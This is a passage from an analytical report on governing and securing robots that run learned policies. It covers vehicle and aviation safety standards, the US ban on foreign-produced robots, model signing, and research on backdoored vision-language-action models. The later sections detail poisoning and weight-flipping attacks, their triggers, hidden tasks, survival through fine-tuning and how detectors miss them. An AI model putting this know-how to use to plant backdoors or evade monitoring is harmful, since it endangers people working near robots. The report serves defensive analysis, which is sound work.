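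These documents rely mostly on ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, to address attacks. The maker lists what needs protection, describes how someone could attack it, and rates the harm and feasibility of each attack. An attack using a deceptive poster could cause severe harm and be easy to carry out, so the maker would have to reduce the risk. The standard also requires a cybersecurity case, an argument that the vehicle is secure enough. But it was written for vehicle electronics in general and gives no method for finding a backdoor or testing a model against printed patterns.

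| Document | Training data | Learned component | Monitoring in service | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Maker must argue that the data are adequate | Part of the safety case | Indicators tied to claims | Requires a security plan and leaves its content to other standards |
| ISO 21448 | Advice in an annex | Advice in an annex | Requires a process for hazards found in use | Excluded |
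| ISO/PAS 8800 | Separate clause | Main subject | Covers measures during operation | Not among the causes in its scope |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Not mentioned in its scope | Part of the whole system | Guidance on activities after release | Outlines cybersecurity considerations |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | No specific requirement | No specific requirement | Requires monitoring for new threats and weaknesses | Main subject |

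### The UN regulation on automated driving

All five are voluntary. On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted the first binding UN rules built on the same method, which cover automated driving systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They apply from level 3 upwards, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists vehicle categories from cars, buses and lorries to light four-wheelers, so the rules don't cover the pavement robot.

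*UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes a draft that requires the system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". This benchmark applies to the system's behaviour, whatever causes it. A careful driver doesn't speed up because someone has stuck tape on a road sign, so an authority could reasonably expect the same of the car. Whether the authority asks for this will depend on the situations in the safety case. If the maker drew them only from ordinary traffic, none would involve an attacker.

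The maker must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from design until the last vehicle is retired. UN News (2026) notes that these systems are subject to audit and that test environments, including simulators, must meet strict criteria for credibility. A simulator that overstates grip on wet roads, for example, would produce thousands of passes that are worthless as evidence. The safety case brings together the claims, arguments and evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, adds that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. Even so, a co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and reports from service than on fixed tests with a pass mark.

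Once vehicles are on the road, the maker must monitor their performance and report to the authorities, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data. A GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summary of a European Commission paper shows how monitoring might detect danger before a crash. Researchers tested two warning signs on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect indicator scores 1, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. The result is promising for detecting gradual deterioration, but not for detecting a dormant backdoor.

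The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to two different vehicle agreements. Members of the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the draft counts as adopted and enters into force on the same day. The secretary of the UNECE working party expected that to happen in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

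The parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains that each member starts its own national process and may decline the text if it gives written reasons. In July, NHTSA began collecting comments, due by July 2027, on voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and management systems. The European Union already has type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which require a safety management system, validation against traffic scenarios and reports on vehicles in use.

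GlobalAutoRegs lists a request to authorise the working group on automated driving to draft amendments to both UN texts, with at least two rounds of changes foreseen. One Dutch proposal would add an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. This would come closer to regulating the model itself than any current UN vehicle rule does. The Dutch paper also lists as an advantage that authorities would not have to re-approve model updates. That would save a great deal of work, but auditing the training procedures does not test how the retrained car drives.

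### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation engineers normally trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They can't do this for a model's weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, therefore developed "learning assurance", which it set out most fully in a 2024 concept paper. For a model that finds the runway in camera images, the process would run as follows:

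1. The developer defines the operating conditions, such as runway widths, approach angles, sunlight and rain.
2. The developer shows that the data cover these conditions and represent them fairly, and keeps separate sets for training and final testing.
3. After training, the developer checks the model's performance and its stability when inputs change slightly.
4. The developer converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer and checks it again, because conversion can change its outputs.
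5. Engineers test the complete system against the original requirements.

If doubt about the model remains after these steps, EASA expects other measures to reduce the risk, such as a monitor or a backup. The model is not allowed to keep learning in flight, so the version in service is the one the developer tested.

EASA also requires applicants to identify security risks specific to machine learning that could affect safety, choose countermeasures and show that they work. The developer of the runway model would therefore consider photographs poisoned by an attacker alongside fog and low sun. ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 would divide these risks between two processes.

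The concept paper is guidance, and it covers AI that assists a pilot or works in a team with one, but not systems with greater autonomy. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI, its first regulatory proposal on the subject.

### A document written to persuade

The maker writes the safety case and wants approval. Critics such as Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, have warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

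The British air force's Nimrod XV230 is the standard example of a failed safety case. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. A safety case for the Nimrod fleet, completed the year before, should have identified the danger of fuel leaking near a hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for decades. The work became a paperwork exercise, and an independent adviser did not stop it.

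That assessor could have inspected the duct itself, but much of the evidence about a learned model consists of the maker's own data, simulator and test scores. Japan raised this problem in October 2026 for vehicles in which one model does all the driving, from camera image to steering. Its paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists limited insight into the model's decisions and difficulty in reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. Britain found that the new regulation contains some requirements with no matching provision for assessing them. Another British paper considers letting suppliers get separate approval for a driving system that several car makers could use, and warns that the parties might withhold information from each other.

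Defenders reply that any form of approval depends partly on what the maker discloses, and that a written argument is easier to challenge than a completed checklist. The reviewer of the delivery robot found the toddler problem because the claim gave a distance and a speed. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for danger. UL 4600's indicators add a check that doesn't depend on anybody's skill at writing, since they show when a robot stops closer to people than its maker claimed.

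This reply is convincing when an assessor can reproduce the evidence, as with the runs that replace the perception model's output. It is much weaker for a claim such as "the model contains no backdoor", because the assessor can confirm that the maker searched for one but has little way to know what the search missed.

### The five coverage questions

These documents contain little on protecting the model file. UL 4600 calls for a security plan, and the vehicle standards rely on ISO/SAE 21434, which can treat model weights like any other valuable data. UN Regulations 155 and 156 set the binding rules on cyberattacks and updates for vehicles.

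Training data get much closer attention, especially in ISO/PAS 8800 and EASA's guidance, but the focus is mostly on quality. A developer must show that the data cover rain, darkness and unusual road users. Of the documents that cover data in detail, only EASA's clearly also addresses who might have tampered with the data.

EASA's guidance also addresses adversarial inputs the most directly. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, and a maker could include deceptive signs in an ISO/SAE 21434 analysis or leave them out. The UN's careful-driver benchmark could cover such signs if authorities choose to apply it that way.

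The safety case limits more of a machine's behaviour than speed and force limits do, because it covers everything the machine does in its setting, including a badly timed stop. But its limits are less definite, since two authorities could disagree about what a careful driver would have done. An arm's speed can be measured, so two engineers with the same instruments should agree on whether it exceeded 250 millimetres a second.

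Monitoring is the strongest part of this approach. UL 4600 links it to individual claims, and the UN regulation will require manufacturers to report what their vehicles do. None of the machinery rules requires such reporting for robots. If the robot company voluntarily followed UL 4600, it would have to act on a rise in near-misses even if nobody had been hurt yet.

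## Restricting robots by country of production

Signed updates and safety cases offer little protection if the robot's maker is the attacker, or if a government can order the maker to attack. Some governments therefore want to control who supplies robots.

The argument for restricting robots by country of production starts from the limits of inspection. A mobile robot contains many chips, a great deal of code and often a learned policy, any of which could hide a dormant function that an inspector's tests miss. Even a perfect inspection would cover only the software installed at the time, which the maker could later replace with a correctly signed update. China's National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese maker might have to cooperate even if its own intentions were good. A hostile supplier could also disable every robot it had sold simultaneously,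 perhaps during a war, whereas ordinary faults affect a few robots at a time.

Dependence is a second concern. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, warned in a comment to the US Commerce Department that competitively priced Chinese industrial robots could make American factories reliant on a rival and bring in products with serious vulnerabilities (FDD (2025)).

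### The decision of 28 July 2026

In the main case, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List on 28 July 2026. Equipment on the list cannot get the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States. The list at first covered particular companies, such as Huawei, and since December 2025 it has also covered whole categories of foreign-made products.

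The FCC (2026) explains that it was legally required to carry out a National Security Determination, which a group of executive-branch agencies convened by the White House had sent it the day before. The FCC did not assess the robots itself. The determination identifies two risks: a supply-chain weakness that could disrupt the economy and national security, and a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure. It mentions that attackers could manipulate a robot's data and movements, spy on Americans through it or "remotely commandeer" it.

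According to FindLaw, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal accidentally discovered how to access the cameras and maps of about 7,000 DJI Romo robot vacuums besides his own. A competent security test could have found this serious flaw before the product went on sale. The case is therefore better evidence for stricter security requirements for household robots than for the claim that inspection cannot find hidden functions.

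### Which robots the ban covers

Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, a law firm's summary, sets out the definition. The robot must move on the ground, operate at a distance from a person and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station. It must also have:

- a sensor that perceives its surroundings;
- a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second;
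- software that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote command.

The software may run on the robot or elsewhere, and explicitly includes AI model weights. The definition excludes connected vehicles, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial robots.

The 40-kilogram delivery robot would therefore be covered, but the warehouse arm would not, because it is bolted to the floor. If the warehouse mounted the arm on a wheeled base and kept the same learned policy, the definition would cover it. Excluding fixed arms also leaves out many of the industrial robots that FDD had warned about.

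A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is a "domestic end product" under US government purchasing rules. The maker must manufacture it in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of the total component cost, rising to 75% in 2029. Suppose a company assembles delivery robots in Ohio and spends $10,000 on parts for each one, $6,000 of it for American parts. These robots count as foreign-produced because the American share is only 60%. Replacing a $600 Korean battery with an American one at the same price would raise the share to 66%, and the ban would no longer apply, even though the software is unchanged.

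Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* explains that the FCC's test for foreign production counts parts from allied countries as foreign and ignores where the robot was designed. According to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*, a robot designed by a foreign company but produced in the United States may fall outside the ban.

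A separate FCC rule, in force since 13 October, bars devices that contain certain "logic-bearing components" from companies named on the Covered List. According to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), the FCC soon used the rule against a dashboard camera and a video transmitter with chips from a Huawei subsidiary. The rule does not cover every company that makes robots abroad.

### Existing models and conditional approval

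The ban applies only to new robot models. The FCC (2026) states in a fact sheet that shops may keep importing and selling models it had already authorised, and that owners may keep using them. A foreign robot with weak security authorised in June 2026 can therefore stay on sale, while a better-protected successor needs special permission. The decision also does not affect purchases by the federal government.

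For a new foreign-produced model, that permission is a conditional approval from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The company must apply by 1 January 2028. Steptoe's summary of the guidance for applicants shows what they have to disclose:

| Subject | What the applicant must provide |
|---|---|
| Software | Country of origin of software and firmware |
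| Updates | Who is responsible for them |
| Remote control | No separate item, but the applicant must disclose arrangements that let foreign persons or governments influence operations or access technology |
| AI models | No separate item on weights, training data or testing |
| Ownership | Shareholders with 5% or more, directors, and any foreign government influence |
| Production | Parts list, countries of origin, sole suppliers, and a dated plan for manufacturing in the United States |

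Sidley says the software question covers "onboard software". If so, an applicant might not have to state the origin of a model that controls the robot from a data centre, even though the definition of a covered robot includes remote software. The department has wide discretion and could still ask. The guidance, as summarised, does not require the applicant to submit any security test.

Approvals have come quickly. The first two went in September to Sweden's Husqvarna, for robotic lawn mowers, and India's ANSCER Robotics, for warehouse vehicles. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists five more in October, including one for South Korea's T-Robotics that covers its entire class of automated guided vehicles. These approvals do not expire as long as the company keeps to its manufacturing plan and passes "updated vetting of the products".

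Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) reports that by 25 November, 71 companies had approvals across robots, drones, routers and power inverters, and the average review had fallen from 40 days to 24. That is enough time to check a company's owners and suppliers, but very little to study how a learned policy behaves. An approval for a whole product class presumably also covers AI models the company has not trained yet.

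### Updates to robots already authorised

Without a separate waiver, the ban would have blocked security fixes. Under FCC rules that took effect in December 2025, once authorised equipment is on the Covered List, its maker may not use the normal procedures for changing it, even for small software changes.

Stopping updates would make existing robots less secure. When a maker releases a fix in other countries, attackers can compare the old and new software, identify the flaw and exploit it in robots that never received the fix. American owners of Unitree robots, for example, would have had no remedy for the Bluetooth flaw disclosed in 2025.

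The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) therefore suspended the restriction on the day of the ban. Until at least 1 January 2029, makers may send software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", including security fixes and changes that keep the robot working with other systems. A learned policy retrained to stay further from people would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether one retrained only to deliver parcels faster would.

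The FCC had already taken similar steps with drones. It banned new foreign models in December 2025 and did not allow updates to existing ones until January 2026, when it permitted them for a year. In May it extended that permission to 2029 for drones and routers. DroneXL's *FCC Extends Foreign Drone Firmware Waiver* (2026) called the May notice the third time the agency had to reverse the practical consequences of its own rules.

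The waiver is sensible, but a hostile maker could still put a backdoor into a robot's weights and send them out as a routine fix, which is the risk that most worries supporters of the ban. The waiver doesn't require anyone to examine those weights, and the FCC's remaining conditions concern compliance with its equipment rules, not the robot's behaviour.

Hardware changes still need individual permission. On 22 October, the FCC allowed Intel to change the hardware of automated vehicles in its factories for one year, the first such waiver for robots. Legal 500 notes that the FCC kept the nature of the changes confidential, so other factory owners can learn little from the case.

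### Drones and connected vehicles

The robot ban is more like the FCC's measure on drones than the Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, although part of its definition comes from the vehicle rule.

| | Ground robots | Drones | Connected vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the restriction | Failing the domestic end product test | Production in a foreign country | A link to China or Russia |
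| Parts | Counted by cost | Critical components listed separately | Covers certain software and connectivity hardware |
| Start | 28 July 2026 | 22 December 2025 | Model year 2027 for software, 2030 for hardware |
| Main exemptions | Approval by the Department of War | Approval by either of two departments; toys; until 2028, drones on a military-cleared list or that meet the domestic test | Authorisation by the Commerce Department |

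The vehicle rule fits the argument about hostile suppliers best because it depends on who supplied the software. A similar rule for robots would have to account for who trained the learned policy. A Swedish lawn mower with no link to China or Russia now needs approval from the Department of War, but would not need it under such a rule.

### Arguments for and against

Supporters of restrictions argue for acting early. In the FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026), Craig Singleton of FDD argues that the government should act before critical infrastructure comes to depend on connected robots, because they can map facilities and might be manipulated remotely. Emerson Alden of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects the danger to grow as robots become more capable. For example, a hijacked humanoid could open the front door as well as film the living room, which a hijacked vacuum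 cleaner can already do.

The robot maker Boston Dynamics, which gains from weaker foreign competition, also welcomed the decision. The FCC's collection contains only praise, but *MassRobotics shares member survey results around FCC restrictions* (Demaitre, 2026) reports that respondents to a survey by MassRobotics, a robotics organisation, split evenly between favourable and unfavourable views.

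Some critics see the restrictions as protectionism, according to IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block*. The conditions for approval give them a good argument. Applicants must include hiring and investment in their plans, though the number of people Husqvarna hires in the United States doesn't affect whether someone can hijack its mowers. The FCC says approved companies in all categories have promised $4.4 billion and 4,700 jobs. On 28 October, President Trump also ordered trade negotiations over robot imports and raised the possibility of tariffs, according to Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026).

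Defenders of the restrictions can fairly argue that domestic factories reduce the supply risk in the determination, because a country that builds its own robots is harder to cut off. The argument is much less convincing for the other risk, cybersecurity. Ghost Robotics is an American company, and its walking robot still accepted steering commands without a password.

The ban also causes problems abroad. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) argues that it harms companies that frequently update their products much more than ordinary trade controls do. The firm also notes that China's commerce ministry has taken countermeasures against the FCC's actions.

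The most serious objection is that these restrictions do not account for where a robot's learned policy comes from. The company in Ohio could download an openly published Chinese model, fine-tune it on a few hundred demonstrations and install it in its delivery robot. Because the download costs nothing, it would not change the share of American components, and the robot would remain a domestic end product. Nobody would have to disclose the model's origin to the FCC. If the model had a backdoor, the robot could still operate on American streets without conditional approval. A model trained entirely in Ohio could also be compromised, since a contractor anywhere can poison the recordings used to train it.

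The publisher of a downloaded model can't change the company's copy afterwards, and outside researchers can study the same weights. Supporters of the ban could therefore argue that the file is less dangerous than a live connection to a foreign maker. This is a good reason to worry more about who controls updates than about who trained the original model. But the case for the ban began with the claim that inspection cannot rule out hidden functions. That is at least as plausible for billions of weights as for a motor or a battery, and the FCC's test counts only the cost of the components.

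The FCC is now applying the same reasoning to the laboratories that test equipment. Under a rule adopted on 29 October, it will recognise only laboratories in the United States and in countries with reciprocal agreements once a transition period ends on 1 December 2028. Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026) reports that 82.3% of the testing currently takes place in China. Using trusted laboratories helps only if they test what is relevant, and so far nobody has asked them to test a learned policy.

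### The five coverage questions

The Covered List does not require protection of the model file. The definition of advanced robots mentions weights only to identify which machines qualify, so the list does not restrict a domestically produced robot even if it has unsigned weights and a default password.

The rules require applicants for conditional approval to state where their software comes from and who updates it, but not what data trained the model. A company whose robot passes the domestic test doesn't have to disclose any of this.

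According to the law firms' summaries, neither the definition nor the guidance includes a requirement on adversarial inputs or a limit on behaviour. An approved delivery robot could still obey instructions on a sign held up to its camera, and the Department of War's approval would not limit its speed on the pavement.

Companies with conditional approval must file quarterly reports, which Sidley says the government will compare with their manufacturing plans. The "updated vetting" of products might eventually include their behaviour, but a company could currently report its manufacturing progress in full without mentioning that its robots had begun to stop too close to people.

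## Whether an untampered model can be trusted to behave as intended

The engineers who would sign a robot's learned policy and the specialists who would secure its training agree on what a signature does. They disagree about how likely a maker is to unknowingly sign a corrupted model and whether anyone could detect the corruption.

### What signing and secure start-up prove

For the warehouse arm, the protection works in five steps:

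1. The maker's release computer calculates a hash of the finished weights file. Changing a single bit of the file would change the hash.
2. The computer signs the hash with a private key that only the maker holds.
3. The robot stores the matching public key where nobody can overwrite it.
4. When the robot starts, a small program built into its processor checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the operating system, which checks the control software, which checks the weights.
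5. If a check fails, the robot refuses to load the file.

If every check passes, the weights are identical to the ones someone signed with the maker's key. This is strong evidence against tampering, provided the key has stayed secret. *Defending the Robotic Brain*, an article by the security company VicOne, describes a flaw (CVE-2026-1442) in how a robot protects its firmware packages. An attacker who obtained the keys could build a legitimate-looking update that installs a malicious model. An old version with a known fault also has a valid signature, so the robot needs a separate rule against reverting to it.

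The check verifies the model only when it loads. In November 2025, *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on vision-language-action models, reported that every existing backdoor attack on them relied on poisoned data. *FlipVLA* (2026) described one that changes a limited number of bits in the trained weights without altering the training data. The arm rejects a stored file changed this way at the next start, but if an intruder changes the bits in working memory after the check, the arm keeps using the altered policy until it restarts or repeats the check.

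None of these steps involves running the model, so the maker's computer will sign even a policy that makes the robot reach for the wrong box whenever it sees a blue sticker.

### BadVLA and GoBA

Two research groups showed that a vision-language-action model can hide such behaviour. In *BadVLA*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who controls the training. They corrupted variants of OpenVLA, the open model on which the hypothetical company builds its arm, and a second open model, SpatialVLA. The trigger was a block of pixels, a red mug or a red stick. In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, known as GoBA, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who can only add recordings to the training data. They tested OpenVLA and π0, a model from Physical Intelligence. Their main trigger was a box with a toxic-material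 label, and the hidden task was to pick up that box and move it to the right side of the table, whatever the user asked for.

Both groups ran their tests in simulation, mostly on LIBERO, a common benchmark with four sets of ten tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket.

| | BadVLA | GoBA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed, no trigger | OpenVLA 93–100%, SpatialVLA 70% | OpenVLA 59–93%, π0 87–99% |
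| Ordinary tasks completed, trigger in view | 0–5% | 0–2.5% |
| Hidden task completed, trigger in view | No hidden task | OpenVLA 58.4%, π0 97.0% on average |

The clean version of OpenVLA scored slightly lower in all four groups, so the wide range of scores under GoBA reflects the difficulty of the tasks. A buyer comparing ordinary scores would have had no reason to reject most of these models.

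BadVLA makes the robot fail without making it do anything in particular. The arm starts normally, then drifts off its path and misses the object. VicOne claims in its article that the robot executes a predefined malicious sequence, but *BadVLA* describes its attack as untargeted and leaves targeted attacks to future work. GoBA is more worrying in this respect because the arm pursues the attacker's goal competently. But when the trigger object was a knife, which is hard to grasp, OpenVLA finished the hidden task in only 25.6% of runs and tried but failed in another 59.0%.

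GoBA also shows why testing can miss a backdoor. With one exception, the models responded only to a trigger of the same size as the one in their training recordings. A tester who suspected that a certain kind of box was the trigger, but held up a larger one, would probably have seen the arm behave normally.

In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) later repeated the BadVLA attack in simulation, where all 2,000 runs with the trigger failed. They then put a backdoored π0.5, the successor to π0, on a physical arm and gave it two tasks, with 30 attempts at each. A clean model succeeded 26 times at the first task and 30 at the second. The backdoored model succeeded 17 and 28 times without the trigger, a purple block, but once at each task with the block in view. Even without the trigger, it succeeded about a third less often than the clean model on the first task, and a careful buyer might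 have noticed that drop.

### Whether further training removes the behaviour

The company that downloads OpenVLA will fine-tune it before selling a robot arm. If fine-tuning reliably erased hidden behaviour, the original model's history would matter much less.

*BadVLA* retrained its corrupted models on clean recordings from a different group of tasks, and the attack kept an average score of 93% across the twelve combinations. The lowest score was 71%, because the score falls when a model does worse than the clean version at ordinary tasks. The published figures imply that the robot still failed almost every time the trigger appeared.

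*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) contradicts this. It reports that after clean fine-tuning, BadVLA succeeded only 31.7% of the time on LIBERO and 36.6% on real-world tasks. The paper promotes a rival attack, INFUSE, and may have fine-tuned the models differently, so it is unclear how persistent BadVLA is.

INFUSE matters more to the company than that dispute because the attack is designed to survive fine-tuning. Its reported success rates after fine-tuning are 95.3% on LIBERO and 79.8% on real-world tasks. Fu and colleagues reproduced the simulated result, and their model failed in every triggered run even after clean fine-tuning. A robot maker therefore can't rely on its own training to remove a backdoor from a downloaded model.

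### How closely the attackers resemble real suppliers

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Closest real counterpart | Would the robot maker's signature expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | The training process | An outside company that trains models for clients | No |
| GoBA | Some of the recordings | A contractor or a publisher of datasets | No |
| INFUSE | The base model before release | A publisher of free models | No |
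| FlipVLA | Selected bits of the finished weights | An intruder with access to the robot | Only if the change is in the stored file |

GoBA's attacker is the easiest to imagine, because one dishonest contractor could produce the roughly 55 malicious recordings used for each group of LIBERO tasks in the main experiments. Each group also has 500 ordinary recordings, as many as the hypothetical company made for its own arm, so about one recording in ten was malicious. The same share of OpenVLA's original training set would be nearly 100,000 recordings. The main experiments don't establish that sparse, mislabelled recordings in massive datasets can hijack a robot, because the dataset was small and the malicious recordings were not sparse. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, nevertheless cites GoBA as evidence for that claim.

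The BadVLA attacker has far more power, including full access to the model and the freedom to change its training. A company that trains models for others has that power. But if it also supplies the updates, it could send a harmful one at any time without hiding a backdoor in advance. A backdoor is more useful to a supplier who will lose access after delivery.

All these attackers also need to know something about where the robot will work. In simulation, the cameras and lighting in the tests match those in training. A contractor who records demonstrations on the company's own arm has nearly the same advantage, but the publisher of a free model doesn't know what cameras its users will install. This may be one reason INFUSE did worse on real robots than in simulation. An attacker who cannot place the trigger could choose an object that will turn up anyway, but then the maker's tests might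 activate the attack.

### What detection and removal achieve

Simple treatments of the camera image, such as compressing it heavily or adding noise, do not help against BadVLA. The attack remained more than 90% effective on average, both in the original paper and in the tests by Fu and colleagues.

Newer detectors monitor the model's internal state while it runs. TrustVLA, by Fu and colleagues, learns from clean runs how the model's internal uncertainty normally develops. When the pattern becomes abnormal, TrustVLA looks for a small region of the image responsible, paints over it and lets the robot continue. *TMT* (2026) describes another detector, which learns how the model represents clean images internally and how those representations change from one layer to the next. The researchers tested this detector on tasks it had not seen before and ran TrustVLA on the same tasks. The third attack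 in their tests, DropVLA, makes the gripper open.

| Attack | TrustVLA, by its developers | TrustVLA, in the TMT tests | TMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 99.5% detected, no false alarms | 100% detected, 0.6% false alarms | 100% detected, 0.6% false alarms |
| INFUSE | 100% detected, no false alarms | Not tested | Not tested |
| GoBA | Not tested | 18% detected, 51% false alarms | 83% detected, 9% false alarms |
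| DropVLA | Not tested | 0.4% detected, 0.4% false alarms | 74% detected, no false alarms |

A detector that is almost perfect against one attack can be useless against another. BadVLA severely disturbs the model, while GoBA produces smooth, purposeful movements that look like ordinary work. The comparison with competing methods may favour TMT, because its developers adapted those methods themselves and made the comparison after the fact.

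TMT's results also depend on an earlier attack, because the detector selects which layers to watch after it has flagged and confirmed an attack on a familiar task. If an attacker needs the backdoor to work only once, that earlier attack might never happen. The part of TMT that doesn't need one caught only 15% of DropVLA attacks on unfamiliar tasks. Even when TMT caught DropVLA, the alarm came on average almost six model outputs after the trigger appeared, by which time the arm might have dropped what it was holding.

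If the warehouse arm packed 1,000 boxes a day, a 9% false-alarm rate would mean about 90 false alarms daily, and staff would soon ignore them. The rate for GoBA fell to 0.6%, or six a day, when the detector had seen clean runs of every task. Detection therefore suits an arm with a fixed routine better than a general-purpose robot, the kind most likely to need a large downloaded model.

There is little evidence from physical robots. TMT caught every GoBA attack on a real arm without a false alarm, but so did an older general-purpose detector that had caught fewer than 1% of GoBA attacks in simulation, so the physical test was probably easy. TrustVLA raised the backdoored arm's success rate with the purple block in view from 1 in 30 to 15 in 30 on one task and 24 in 30 on the other.

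Both methods need access to the model's internal calculations, which a buyer does not have if the model runs on a supplier's server. Fu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who design a backdoor to evade their detector. Both detectors respond only when a trigger is present, so a maker cannot use them to check whether a model with a dormant backdoor is safe to sign.

Removal is at an earlier stage. In a preliminary experiment, *TMT* retrained corrupted models to behave with the trigger present as they did without it. Success with the trigger in view rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96%, and ordinary performance changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. However, the method uses matching scenes with and without the trigger, so the defender must already know what the trigger is. Fu and colleagues tested a repair that does not require this knowledge, but it left BadVLA almost fully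 effective and INFUSE about 60% effective. Another such repair ruined the model's ordinary performance.

### What records of a model's origin add

Some suppliers would extend the signature to cover training. With signed provenance, the computer that trains the model signs a statement linking the hashes of the recordings, the base model and the training program to the hash of the resulting weights. An AI bill of materials lists similar inputs in a standard format that customers' software can read. SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats companies already use to list software components, now have fields for models and datasets.

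Such records would let the robot company catch anyone who swapped a recording between the studio and the training computer. Like the audit trail in ETSI's standard, they would also help the company trace the affected robot arms. Contractors may be less tempted to corrupt their recordings if they know their names are attached.

But in the GoBA scenario, the record would accurately list the 55 bad recordings, their hashes and the contractor who made them, and nothing in it would show that the recordings were malicious. In the BadVLA scenario, the attacker runs the training and would probably write the record as well. An outsider could try to check the record by repeating the training, but this is expensive for a large model and rarely reproduces exactly the same weights. Provenance therefore helps most with detecting tampering in transit between honest parties and with tracing affected robots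 after an attack is discovered.

### Whether the threat has left the laboratory

Engineers who favour securing the software first have a strong counterargument. Known compromises of robots came through default passwords, open ports and careless Bluetooth code, and nobody has found a backdoored model in a working robot. A company with a limited budget should therefore fix the weaknesses attackers can already exploit.

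The claim appears to hold, at least in published work. None of the studies discussed here, the latest from November 2026, reports a corrupted model in commercial use. VicOne sells robot security and would have good reason to publicise a case, but its examples of corrupted models come from research, and its examples of vulnerable products involve ordinary flaws.

The absence of known cases offers only limited reassurance. Few robots in commercial use run a vision-language-action model, so attackers have had few targets. If a backdoor did cause an accident, operators would probably blame an ordinary model error. The detectors that might reveal a backdoor date from 2026 and work unevenly even on attacks that researchers planted themselves.

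The reply is still right about priorities, but a signed model is not necessarily trustworthy. The experiments show that a model can pass ordinary tests and still contain behaviour its maker never intended, even after fine-tuning. They do not show how often this happens outside the laboratory.

A blind trial would largely settle whether makers can detect models with hidden behaviour. One group would prepare a large set of robot models and plant hidden behaviour in some of them, including by methods designed to defeat known detectors. Other groups would receive only what a real buyer gets and would have to identify the corrupt models before seeing any trigger. If they succeeded with few false alarms, a maker could run the same check before signing a model, and every robot could then use the signature to confirm that its model had passed. If they failed, regulators would have good grounds to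 reject any inspection of the model as evidence of how the robot will behave.

Finding out how common backdoored models are would require operators to keep the exact model weights and camera images from unexplained incidents, so that investigators could replay each scene with and without each object in view. Without the weights and images, nobody could distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary mistake.

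## Whether independent limits can contain a corrupted model

A separate controller that limits how fast a robot moves, how hard it presses and where it goes may prevent a backdoor in the robot's learned policy from injuring anyone, even if the robot still delivers the wrong boxes. Whether it does depends partly on the kind of harm. It also depends on whether the controller has a safe state to put the robot into, sensors that the attacker has not deceived and settings that the attacker cannot change.

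### A staircase and a box of tablets

Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm delivers medicines in a hospital at night, and someone has planted two backdoors in its policy. One trigger sends the robot towards a staircase, and the other makes it pick up the box of tablets next to the correct one. An independent safety controller enforces four limits. The controller reacts in 0.2 seconds, and the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared.

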